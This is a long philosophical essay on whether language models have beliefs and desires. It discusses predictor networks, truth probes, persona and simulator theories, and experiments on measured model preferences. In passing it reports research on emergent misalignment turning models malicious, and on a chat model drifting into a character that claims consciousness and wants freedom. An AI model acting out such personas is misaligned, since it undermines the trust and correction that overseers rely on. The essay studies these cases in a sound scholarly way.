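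This limit allows changes in something that is already an agent. Milligan has to notice that the opera is over before applauding, and this doesn't count against the disposition. By the same standard, the depressed person has beliefs, since they would only have to recover a desire. The network doesn't have beliefs by this standard, because the device supplies the wanting, the choosing and the pressing. The limit seems right to me, because almost any state of any object would guide successful action if we could build the rest of an agent around it.

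Without the limit, the dispositional reading would give a city map beliefs about the streets, because a traveller who wants to reach the station will get there by following the map if the streets are as it shows. An encyclopedia would likewise have beliefs about nearly everything.

The network is a better candidate than either of these. Its activations change with each new letter in a way that fits the evidence, whereas a printed map stays the same when a street closes. The activations also contribute to the network's output without needing a reader. But a barometer connected to a printer could have both features, so they can't be enough for belief.

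A full-sized base model is a harder case. It already combines many internal states to produce varied text, and a prompt that describes someone's goals can change what it writes without changing its weights. If such a prompt gives the model a desire, it does so without anyone building an agent around the model.

Post-training is a more drastic addition because it changes the weights, but it could help test the dispositional reading. Researchers could look for a state in a base model that carries some fact, such as which of two shops is open, and then look for the same state in the assistant trained from it. Suppose the assistant sends a customer to the open shop, and reversing the state makes it recommend the other one. If the connections from this state to the output had hardly changed during post-training, the assistant would seem to be using something the base model already had. If post-training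 had built those connections, it would be more like attaching the device with the buttons.

### What a model that wanted low loss would believe

The earlier evidence did not establish that a predictor wants low loss. If a predictor did want this, it would have something to succeed at, so the belief rule could give its states content.

After the letters AA, a perfect predictor of Mess3 gives A a probability of about 0.76, and B and C about 0.12 each. The loss is 0.28 if the next letter is A and 2.10 if it is B or C. The prediction therefore satisfies the desire if the next letter is A, whatever state the source is in. By the belief rule, the AA pattern is a belief that the next letter will be A, not a belief about the source's hidden state.

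If the network desired low loss over a longer stretch of text, it would have a use for distinctions that don't affect the next letter. Its beliefs could then be about several letters to come, but they would still be about letters. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same strings with the same probabilities. A desire for low loss would be satisfied equally well whichever mechanism produced the text, so it can't determine which one the network has beliefs about.

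The same goes for a language model. When it predicts "France" after "Paris is the capital of", the loss is low if the writer wrote "France". The real location of Paris affects the loss only by affecting what people write. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might come to represent physics because this helps it predict a physics textbook. This is a good explanation of why a model would carry information about physics. But, as with the saying about lightning, if the textbook contains a mistake, the model predicts successfully by repeating it.

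The cookie belief was about the cupboard because people with different desires all needed the cookies to be there to get what they wanted. A model whose only desire is about text doesn't have this variety of desires.

A predictor that cares only about loss might make up for its lack of other desires with a variety of other beliefs. Suppose a model has a state that carries the information that a certain bridge is open. This state leads it to predict the word "open" in an engineer's report, but "closed" in a letter from someone who is lying about the bridge and in a postcard from a tourist who has the facts wrong. If the model is right about all three writers, each prediction succeeds only if the bridge is open. So such a predictor could have beliefs about the bridge if it kept track of the facts separately from what each writer thinks and wants to say.

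This argument assumes that the model's other states mean "this writer is lying" and "this writer is wrong". If we instead take them to mean "this writer contradicts the engineers", we need only a belief about what engineers write, not one about the bridge. As with the umbrella, different sets of contents can explain the same behaviour. Granting the model a desire for low loss therefore gives it beliefs about text quite easily, but gives it beliefs about the world only if we interpret many of its states favourably at once.

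### Creatures that watch the weather

All of this assumes that belief needs a connection with action. Strawson's best-known challenge to views of this kind is a story about the Weather Watchers. Roughley's *Wanting and Affect* describes them as having wants about the weather but no motivation to act on those wants. Strawson uses them to argue that wanting something is not a disposition to act.

Milligan gives a milder example from ordinary life. Someone's friend has written a paper about a strange substance on a distant planet. Out of friendship, this person wants the paper's theory to be true, and so wants the substance to be what the friend says it is. Nothing they do could affect what the substance is, and they may have no inclination to do anything.

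Success semantics can account for the friend, who is an agent and could at least bet on the theory. The Weather Watchers are a bigger problem. If one of them sees dark clouds and thinks rain is coming, the thought leads to no behaviour that could succeed or fail, so the belief rule gives it no content. The desire rule likewise gives no content to the hope for sunshine. A defender might say that the creature would go indoors if it could act, but that would make it an agent, which Strawson's limit rules out.

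I find it hard to deny that such creatures could think about the weather. A more modest response than denial is to treat success semantics as a theory of belief in agents, and leave other believers to other theories. But we could then no longer use it to show that a predictor which isn't an agent has no beliefs.

The Weather Watchers are not a model for the network, though, because they have desires and the network has none. The network also produces outputs, whereas the Watchers do not act. Roughley imagines watchers who have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, which Roughley considers enough for wanting. Roughley adds that they could not want anything without being able to believe, since wanting something to be so requires a conception of things being so. But belief arguably doesn't depend on wanting.

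If Roughley is right, there could be watchers who expect rain and don't care whether it comes. They would be the true counterpart of a predictor with no desires. They are easy to imagine, but perhaps only because we picture them as conscious and thinking about rain much as we do.

Strawson would not let us extend the story of the Weather Watchers to an unconscious machine. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson defines a mental being as one that has experiences or is currently capable of them, and holds that only mental beings have mental properties. One example is a machine that sorts discs from squares as they pass over a round hole and a square hole. We count sorting these shapes as a mental ability in people, but on Strawson's definition it can't be one in the machine. A predictor without experience would therefore have no beliefs, however sophisticated its internal states were. Strawson offers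 this as an intuition, not an argument, and does not claim that no machine could ever have experience. So the Weather Watchers give us a reason to doubt that all belief depends on action, but they don't show that the network has beliefs.

### Shanahan's denial and four standards for belief

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan denies that a base model believes anything, for reasons unrelated to desire. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, quote his view that such a model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that a model might keep track of what is true in order to predict well.

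The Mess3 experiment supports this reply, since a network that learned only to predict letters came to carry information about something else. But the reply concerns information rather than belief, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves allow that a system could represent the world and still be too disorganised in its behaviour to have beliefs and desires.

Shanahan also objects that a bare model cannot check its words against the world, which seems to me the stronger objection. The small network receives its evidence directly from the source its states are supposed to be about, while a model that reads about a bridge receives only what people have written. However, a prompt can contain new evidence, and a model can change its predictions in response. The objection therefore works better against the claim that a model can find out the facts for itself than against the claim that it has any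 beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | How the small network does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where we would expect the model to be right | It closely matches the ideal observer |
| Coherence | The states are consistent with one another, across rephrasings and logical combinations | The probabilities fit together, but there are no sentences to rephrase or combine |
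| Uniformity | The same kind of state does the job across different subjects | Each network has only one subject |
| Use | The model uses the state, in a role suited to belief, to produce its output | Shai and colleagues did not alter the state to see what would change |

For language models, researchers usually test these standards with a probe, a small separate program that learns to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. Some early probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negative sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, but not truth itself.

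Later probes have done better. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe evidence that large models represent true and false statements consistently across datasets, though one study found two separate patterns, one of which depends on whether the sentence is negative. They report no consensus on whether these models have beliefs.

Friedman and Duede also argue that a probe can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent, but it varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. To tell them apart, we would have to change the stakes and watch what happens. That is difficult with a system that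 has no desires, because it has nothing at stake.

"Use" raises a similar problem. Herrmann and Levinstein say that true beliefs help a full agent to get what it wants, and that even in a model without desires, true beliefs should help to explain skilful performance. But performance is skilful only by some standard. They acknowledge that a model trying to tell the truth and one trying to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but would behave quite differently.

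Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model used the activations that seemed to mark statements as true or false. They altered those activations while asking the model whether various statements were true. If the model answers correctly less often after the change, this is evidence that it was using them. But correctness is the researchers' standard. If the model had wanted to give wrong answers, the same change would have helped it.

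"Use" needs a criterion of success, but that criterion doesn't have to be the model's own desire. It could come from the model's function or from the people who use the model. A model with no desires could therefore meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and still have no beliefs according to success semantics. They can accept this, since part of their aim is to find states that we can usefully treat as beliefs.

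One of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations does include a desire. Someone who wants to save money asks a model whether to buy a $50 record player or a $75 one. Researchers then alter the model's state that represents 75 as bigger than 50. If the model then recommends the $75 player on the grounds that it is cheaper, this suggests that it was using that state. The advice is a failure because the person in the prompt wants to save money.

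## A character in generated text: can its desires do the work?

A base model with no desires can still continue a ransom note or a job application in the voice of a person with an aim. That person is a character, a speaker or agent that the model portrays in text. Perhaps some state inside the model works as the character's desire. If so, the belief rule could apply to a base model even if the model has no desire for low loss and engineers have attached nothing to it.

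### One bishop and two goals

Chess is a good test case because a game's list of moves determines where every piece stands. Suppose a researcher gives a base model two texts containing the same unfinished game, in which White's queen could take a black bishop. One text begins with a note that White badly needs to win. In the other, White is a father secretly trying to lose to his daughter. The model has to write White's next move.

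If no black piece defends the bishop, taking it wins a piece for nothing. If some piece does defend it, Black will take the queen in return, which is a terrible trade for White. The right move therefore depends on the goal as well as the board:

| | Bishop undefended | Bishop defended |
|---|---|---|
| Player who needs to win | Takes it | Leaves it alone |
| Father who wants to lose | Leaves it alone | Takes it and loses the queen |

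Suppose the model has an internal state, the bishop state, that is active when the bishop is undefended. In one text it leads to a capture, which helps White win if the bishop is undefended. In the other it leads the father to leave the bishop alone, which helps him lose if the bishop is undefended, since taking it would put him ahead. The desires and the moves differ, but the condition for success is the same, as it was for the cookies in the cupboard. By the belief rule, the bishop state is a belief that the bishop is undefended.

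The father matters to this argument because, if the model had only written moves for people who wanted to win, the bishop state might be no more than an urge to take the bishop. Such an urge would push the father towards the capture too.

The umbrella problem remains. Suppose we read the bishop state as a belief that the bishop is defended, and suppose the first player wants to lose and the father wants to win. If we reverse everything else about the game in the same way, every move makes as much sense as before. The note at the top of each text doesn't rule this out. A reader can learn from the note what the player wants, but we still need to know what the state that the note produces inside the model is a desire for.

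Whyte's account of basic desires could help here. Suppose the text records several games between the same two people. A player who needs to win will often repeat an opening that has just won, while a player who is trying to lose will go back to one that lost. A good predictor should continue each text accordingly, and it can do so with fixed weights because the earlier games are part of its input. Winning would then reinforce the first player's behaviour, and losing would reinforce the second's. We could discover this from the results of the games, without assuming anything about what either player believes. A character might therefore pass the test that the supposed desire for low loss failed, although researchers would have to check that models continue such texts this way.

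### How to test for it

Watching the model's moves would not be enough to show that it works like this. Researchers would have to take three steps:

1. **Find the bishop state.** They could train a probe on the texts about winning to tell from the model's activations whether a piece is undefended, then try it on the texts about losing. If it failed there, the model might have a separate state for each kind of player.
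2. **Change the bishop state and leave the text alone.** Switching the state from "undefended" to "defended" should make the first player less likely to take the bishop and the father more likely to.
3. **Change the goal and leave the bishop state alone.** Copying the activations that carry the goal from one text into the other should reverse the bishop state's effect.

Suppose the model gives the capture a probability of 0.8 for the player who needs to win and 0.05 for the father, and that these become 0.1 and 0.6 after researchers switch the bishop state. Bad chess would not explain this, because a model that simply wrote weak moves for the father would not give the capture a high probability exactly when its internal state marked the bishop as defended.

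*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes two experiments on small networks trained only to predict text, and each covers about half of this test. For one, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A-authors believe one set of propositions, B-authors believe another, and O-authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article contained ten propositions from a single, unnamed author.

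Andreas trained a network on 10,000 of these articles. By the fifth token of a new article, a simple probe could identify from the network's activations which kind of author had written it, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-authors' articles, it wrote their propositions 89% of the time. So the network had a state that reflected an author's beliefs, and that state influenced what it wrote. But all the authors had the same aim, to write down what they believed, so the experiment never combined a belief with a different desire.

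In the other experiment, from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held this unit at a high or low value, the network wrote praise or complaints respectively. The unit's state is more like an intention, since it concerns what the reviewer is trying to convey. The experiment varied this aim but, as Andreas describes it, did not also follow a state about the product, such as whether a pair of trousers had split, to see how the two combined.

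The chess test would need both the bishop state and the goal state in one model. Andreas also offers a way to tell beliefs from desires. A belief carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, while a desire carries little about that but a lot about what the agent does. By this standard, the bishop state is belief-like because it changes with the moves on the board, and the goal state is desire-like because it stays the same throughout the game. That would help with cases like "accountant", where it was unclear whether a model had a desire to write the word or a belief that it was coming. It doesn't help with the umbrella problem, because a belief that the bishop is defended would carry exactly as much information about the moves.

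### From simulators to persona selection

The idea that a language model can portray agents without being one became popular in 2022. It got its usual name from Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay about the GPT family of models by the writer known as janus. GPT does not seem to pursue any goal across all its outputs, but the right prompt can make it behave as if it had one. Janus's explanation was that GPT is a simulator, and that the things it simulates, or simulacra, may or may not be agents. The simulator relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to the people who live under them.

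Andreas explained why training on prediction would produce something like this. People's beliefs and desires lead them to form intentions, which guide the words they write. A model is trained only on the words. But one person usually writes a whole document, so working out what that person believes and wants helps predict the rest.

This can happen even when nobody has described the person. Andreas imagines a model that has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then, by chance, picks the word "sentient". The model was not committed to an author with that belief before it picked the word, but to continue plausibly it now has to work out what else such an author would believe. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on the writing of people who disagree to have beliefs of its own, and that only the agents it is modelling at the time have beliefs.

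*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the idea to chatbots. It argues that we can describe a chatbot's behaviour with ordinary words like "believes" and "wants" if we take the chatbot to be playing a role. We can then say that the character is lying, for example, without crediting the model with human traits it lacks. This is consistent with Shanahan's denial that a bare model believes anything.

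Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, have since developed the idea into a theory of how assistants come about. According to *The Persona Selection Model*, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They illustrate the first stage with a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has wanted the same job for his whole career. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, a model has to connect what David wants with what he knows about Linda's plans.

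Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to talk about the beliefs and goals of the characters Linda and David, but risky to talk about those of the model. They leave open whether the model has any goals apart from its characters' goals. One extreme view is that the model is an alien actor playing the characters for its own purposes. The opposite extreme is that it resembles a computer's operating system, which runs programs regardless of what they do. Marks and colleagues note that most people take the second view of base models.

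In one of their experiments, they wrote dialogues in which a user promises to flip a coin and request one of two tasks depending on the result. The finished assistant likes one of the tasks and dislikes the other (for example, helping to poison a city's water supply). The text broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Over 50 versions, the assistant favoured the result that led to the task it liked, while its base model typically gave heads and tails about the same probability.

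This is some evidence that the base model had no desire about how the story came out. But the researchers chose tasks to match the assistant's preferences, so they might have missed a quite different desire in the base model.

### Who has the desire?

If something does want White to lose, it could be the model, the model's activity during this one text, or the father. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question about chat assistants, and their answers depend on what they think a desire is.

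Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Levinstein state it in terms close to the belief rule, on which a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote them. Unlike success semantics, interpretationism doesn't require an internal state that corresponds to the goal. If a program chose its moves from an enormous prefilled table, an interpretationist could say it wanted to win, but under the desire rule it would have no such desire, because no state in it corresponds to winning.

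Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show what interpretationism can add. They start from the idea that a language model is like a photocopier, which passes on the meaning that people gave to the original text. The comparison works surprisingly well even for new sentences, but less well when a model makes up a new name for a new thing, because no human author has used the name that way. An interpretationist can say that the model intended the name to refer to that thing.

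Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied the view to what ChatGPT wants. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) reports their argument that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts everything a model does, so we should attribute these states to instances, such as the model taking part in one conversation. On their account, each instance of ChatGPT wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals its prompt gives it. An instance of a base model would have only the goals from its prompt.

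Beckmann and Butlin object that this leaves out characters that nobody asked for. During a long conversation, for example, a chat model may gradually become a character who claims to be conscious and wants freedom. Someone predicting its behaviour from the standard goals and the prompt would miss this change.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, leaves open whether any of these states are real. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, and quasi-beliefs work in the same way. Interpretationists define belief and desire like this too, but Chalmers doesn't offer his definitions as an account of genuine belief and desire. Even someone who thinks that language models have no minds can therefore agree that the father in the chess text quasi-wants to lose. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds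 the terms useful because we can use them to describe what a model seems to believe or want without crediting it with human beliefs and desires. But showing that a base model has quasi-desires doesn't settle whether it has the desires that success semantics needs.

Chalmers attributes the quasi-desires to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, even if several computers or models take turns producing it. Beckmann and Butlin think the thread is the wrong unit. When one model takes over from another partway through, it can process the earlier words but can't use the earlier model's stored activations. If the first model had already selected a rhyme for the next line, the second may select a different one. They conclude that the conversation contains two minds in turn, if it contains any.

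They argue for three other candidates:

| Candidate | What counts as one mind | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | One model's processing of one conversation, whichever computers do the work | Its values may change completely partway through |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | A new persona would begin life with the stored thoughts of another |
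| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one persona, in every conversation | No memories pass between conversations, so one mind could believe contradictory things |

The model-persona view sounds the strangest, but Beckmann and Butlin give it some intuitive appeal with the example of someone who grows attached to a character over a long conversation and then loses their account. If this person started again with the same model and coaxed the same character back, they would naturally feel that they had found an old friend again.

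None of the three candidates fits the chess player very well. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable profile that a model keeps returning to, like the helpful assistant. They think a part such as Darwin is only a shallow role on top of the persona. A father who throws one game of chess is surely such a role, which leaves the virtual instance as the one with the desire to lose.

But a base model may also write Black's moves. If both players need to win, the same virtual instance would want each of them to beat the other. On each move, only the desire of the player whose turn it is would have any effect. A chat assistant mostly avoids this problem because it writes only one side of the conversation. For a base model, it is more natural to attribute each desire to a character, and to treat the character as a pattern in how the model processes that player's moves.

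### Does the model believe what its character says?

In the chess example, the player's view of the board matches the model's representation of it, but characters are often wrong. If a player has overlooked the piece that defends the bishop, a good predictor has to track the player's mistaken view as well as the real position.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for a separation of this kind. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin and five of them general types, and repeated the main tests on a smaller model. Both models had received post-training, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

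For each character, the researchers collected 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once thought filled space. A probe trained on 800 true and 800 false sentences scored each statement on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

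They also tested the models' behaviour by presenting one of the false claims as a model's own statement, replying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and recording whether the model stood by it. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

A prompt describing the character was enough to make Llama identify itself as that person every time. Further training on 300 answers in the character's voice had almost the same effect on identity and made the model's opinions fit the character better. More thorough character training, which also trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself, went further. For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. The results for Llama were:

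| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the rise in score was measured on falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them, and the behaviour on a different set of 390 false statements covering a range of topics.

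After training on 300 answers, the model usually retracted the character's false beliefs when challenged, often without leaving the role. When challenged on true statements that the character would have accepted, it maintained them 65% of the time, so it wasn't simply retracting whatever was challenged. In this condition, the model seems to play a Darwin who talks about the aether while its own record of the facts stays mostly unchanged. Thorough character training begins to change that record too.

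Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may detect how plausible or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. The false statements that the characters accepted are plausible, and they scored 0.43 after the lighter training, but most of that score was there before the training. Still, the scores weakly predicted behaviour, since statements that scored higher were more likely to survive a challenge (correlation 0.21).

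The researchers also found that one direction in the model's activations separates claims a character would accept from claims they would reject, and that this direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the one that separates true claims from false ones. If the first direction drives what the character says, then it is a better candidate, on the belief rule, for Darwin's belief in the aether than anything the truth probe measures. The model would then contain one state that the character acts on and another that marks the same claim as false.

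Other evidence suggests less separation between a character's beliefs and the model's. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which a direction that marked claims as true or false came to depend on the persona the model had adopted. They suggest that a change of persona alters how a model represents the truth, while a shallow role does not. If that is right, whether a character and its model share beliefs depends on how the model came to portray that character.

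### Does a described desire count?

A character's desire can come from a prompt and still be real, because the desire rule concerns what a state causes now, not where it came from. Someone typed that the father wants to lose, and could as easily have typed that he wants to win. But people's desires also have outside causes, such as an advertisement or a friend's enthusiasm, and are no less their own for that. Some characters also appear without anyone asking for them. In Andreas's example, an author who believed in sentient rutabagas appeared because the program happened to pick an unlikely word.

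A character's desire is also short-lived. When the text ends, nothing in the model still wants White to lose. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch thinks that no subject lasts even through a conversation, because almost nothing except the words connects one step to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores activations from earlier words and draws on them when it writes later ones. They tested this with a chat model, Qwen 3 32B, that had drifted into a mystical character. When asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. When they altered the stored activations from its earlier replies but left the conversation's text unchanged, it called itself a language model all ten times. So the character was partly sustained by an internal state, not determined by the words alone.

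A desire can give a belief its content even if, like Prema's craving, it might pass in a minute. Characters can also last longer. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) built one into pretraining by adding short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents. The comments all came from a speaker with the same values, and the models learned to predict them. This speaker's values affected the finished assistants' choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, but only if post-training linked the assistant to the speaker.

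The most serious doubt is that the model may only describe the character's desire. A novelist can write convincingly about a murderer's wish to kill without wanting anyone dead. The novelist has to represent the wish, and that representation affects every sentence the murderer speaks, but it is still a belief about the murderer.

One answer is that a model's characters aren't fictional in the way that a novel's are. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* contrasts them with Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo himself has no effect on us, since Tolkien's story is what moves us, whereas a language model responds to what we write. The essay borrows Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which isn't made of metal and may exist on several computers at once. We call the cart virtual, not fictional, because it does what a cart is for.

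This works better for a character in conversation with someone than for the father in the chess text, who has nobody outside the text to respond to. If a person were playing Black, the father would be replying to real moves, and his desire to lose could affect a real game.

A more general answer is that the goal state drives the output, whatever its origin. If changing that state turns captures into retreats, it does what the desire rule requires of a desire. But the novelist's idea of the murderer also drives output. It is merely an idea because the wish to kill has control only through the novelist's own desire to write a good book. The novelist could let the murderer repent if an editor asked for a happier ending.

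A base model doesn't seem to have anything that plays the novelist's role. The evidence from training and from generated text gave little reason to think it wants low loss, and the coin-flip experiment found no sign that it cared which task came up. If no further desire lies behind the father's, then the goal state combines with the bishop state to produce a move, without acting through an author's desires.

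But someone could still call the goal state a prediction. On this reading, the model represents that White wants to lose, and training has made it output whatever such a person would do, with no desire involved. The state drives the output in the same way on both readings, so that causal fact can't decide between them.

A person playing chess represents the opponent's wish to win and uses it to anticipate the opponent's moves, but never makes a move in order to fulfil it. In a base model that writes both sides, the state that represents White's goal would help the model anticipate White's replies when choosing Black's moves, and would determine the move on White's turns. The same state would work as a belief about White on Black's turns and as White's desire on White's own. Nothing in a human mind works quite like this, except perhaps when someone plays chess against themselves.

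Under the desire rule, whether a state is a desire depends only on what it tends to cause in combination with beliefs. This supports counting the goal state as a desire on the turns when it selects the moves. Someone who finds this too permissive has a reason to add a condition to success semantics, for example that a desire must belong to an agent that isn't just a role something else is playing. But they would then need to explain what distinguishes an agent from a role without relying on the agent having real desires.

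### Can the character's desires give the model beliefs?

Even if the father does want to lose, the bishop state doesn't belong only to him. The same state is there when the model writes for a player who wants to win or a commentator who wants to explain the game, much as travellers with different destinations can use the same city map without giving the map any beliefs. The belief rule requires a belief to combine with the agent's own desires. If the desires belong to the characters and the state belongs to the model, no single agent seems to have both.

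The map is an imperfect comparison, because a traveller's desire and actions are outside the map, while the character's goal state is in the same network as the bishop state and the two produce the move together. The case also differs from the device with three buttons, whose connections the engineers chose, because training has already connected the bishop state to whatever goals a text might introduce. Strawson's limit on dispositions, which excludes turning something into an agent, is therefore less of an obstacle here.

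While the model is writing a character's moves, it seems best to say that the character believes the bishop is undefended. The model has the state that these characters' beliefs share. Whether we call this state the model's own belief is partly a choice of words, since no desire is present between texts for it to combine with. On the dispositional reading, we could say that the model has the belief all along.

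When characters with different aims share a state, their variety helps settle what the state is about, an advantage that a single desire for low loss lacked. González de Prado Salas worried that animals and young children act on their beliefs in too few ways to settle what those beliefs are about. A base model can portray people with a wide variety of aims. If one state guides the moves of players who want to win, lose, draw or save a favourite piece, and also guides an honest commentator's remarks, few conditions other than the bishop's being undefended will help them all get what they want.

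However, this works only if the state is shared. If a model had a different bishop state for each kind of player, each state would combine with only one desire, and the variety of desires would not narrow down any state's content. The chess test therefore has to check that a probe trained on one kind of text works on the other.

There is also a limit on what such beliefs can be about. In chess, the moves in the text determine whether the bishop is undefended, but most stories are different. Suppose a base model writes about a woman who wants to reach Marseille by evening and takes a train from Paris. She gets what she wants if the story has her arrive by then, regardless of the real timetable. The rest of the text therefore satisfies or frustrates her desire, much as it would a desire for low loss, so her desire can't by itself make any of the model's states a belief about French railways.

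That changes if someone acts on the output. A base model can write a character who wants to help a reader get to Marseille, for instance by continuing a letter of travel advice, and a real person might follow the advice. The character's desire would then be satisfied only if that person arrived, which depends on the real trains. But a base model will just as readily continue a letter from someone who doesn't care whether the reader arrives, or who wants them to miss the train.

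## A chat model with measured preferences: do they act as desires?

A base model will write for someone who wants the traveller to reach Marseille or for someone who doesn't, depending on the text. Post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the model's default. Researchers have measured what these assistants seem to prefer and tested whether those preferences affect their other behaviour. The experiments show what would count as evidence of a desire, and so what a base model would have to do to provide it.

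### From choices to a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed the method that several later experiments use. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two of these events and required the model to answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. The researchers asked every question in both orders, in case a model favoured the option that came first.

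They then looked for a single scale that would explain all of a model's answers. On this scale, each outcome has an average utility μ, a number for how strongly the model prefers it, and a spread σ, for how much this varies from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish has 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 92% of the time.

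A model's answers need not fit any such scale. Someone who answered at random would choose x over y, y over z and z over x, or the reverse, in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models did this less than 1% of the time, and the scale generally fitted larger models' answers better.

Some results suggest that the preferences combine with beliefs. In the more capable models, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. In these models, a situation also had higher utility if it was likely to lead to a good outcome. This pattern disappeared when unrealistic chances replaced the realistic ones.

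However, all of this evidence consists of answers to questions. Nothing in the prompt suggests that choosing the parrot will get the model a parrot. Since the model has no reason to believe that answering "A" will bring anything about, its answers are little evidence of a desire under the desire rule. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. So the ranking carries over to a different kind of question, but the model still isn't doing anything to save a painting. Similarly, many people would say they want a better town library but have never done anything to get one.

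### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven post-trained models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, a chance to act on their preferences. They fitted four preference rankings for each model: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. In the species ranking, every model put saving 60 humans at the top and saving one cockroach near the bottom.

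The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, each piece was competing against others, and a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. In one version, this outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two pieces without being told which outcome went with which piece. They compared 8,400 pairs and declared more than half of them ties, which the percentages below exclude.

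A lack of difference would mean little if the models couldn't write any better or the judges couldn't tell. The researchers therefore tried other changes to the prompt in the same four tasks:

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | A children's hospital project | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
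| Appeal for the greatest possible effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A preferred outcome made no clear difference for any model on any task, whereas the appeal for effort did in 25 of the 28 model-task combinations. The preferred outcome still made no clear difference when the two outcomes were further apart in a model's ranking, or when the models could reason before writing their essays.

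This matters for success semantics because a desire has to guide action as well as answers about what one wants. If a model wants 60 people to live and believes that the best essay will save them, it should write a better essay than it would to save a cockroach. The models' preferences did not combine with what the prompt told them to produce better essays.

There are several ways in which the test could miss a desire:

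- **The models may not believe in the sponsor.** A desire gives no reason to work harder for a prize that one thinks is imaginary. But a harmful prize did change the quality of the work, so the models weren't simply ignoring what the prompt said about prizes.
- **Another desire may be stronger.** A doctor can care more about one patient than another and treat both equally well. Post-training may likewise give a model a strong tendency to do every job to the same standard.
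- **The models may not know that they could do better.** Wanting to win leads to extra effort only if one believes that extra effort is possible and would help. The direct appeal may have supplied that belief.
- **The effect may be small or limited to other models.** The interval leaves room for a slight advantage, and cost kept the researchers from testing the newest frontier models.

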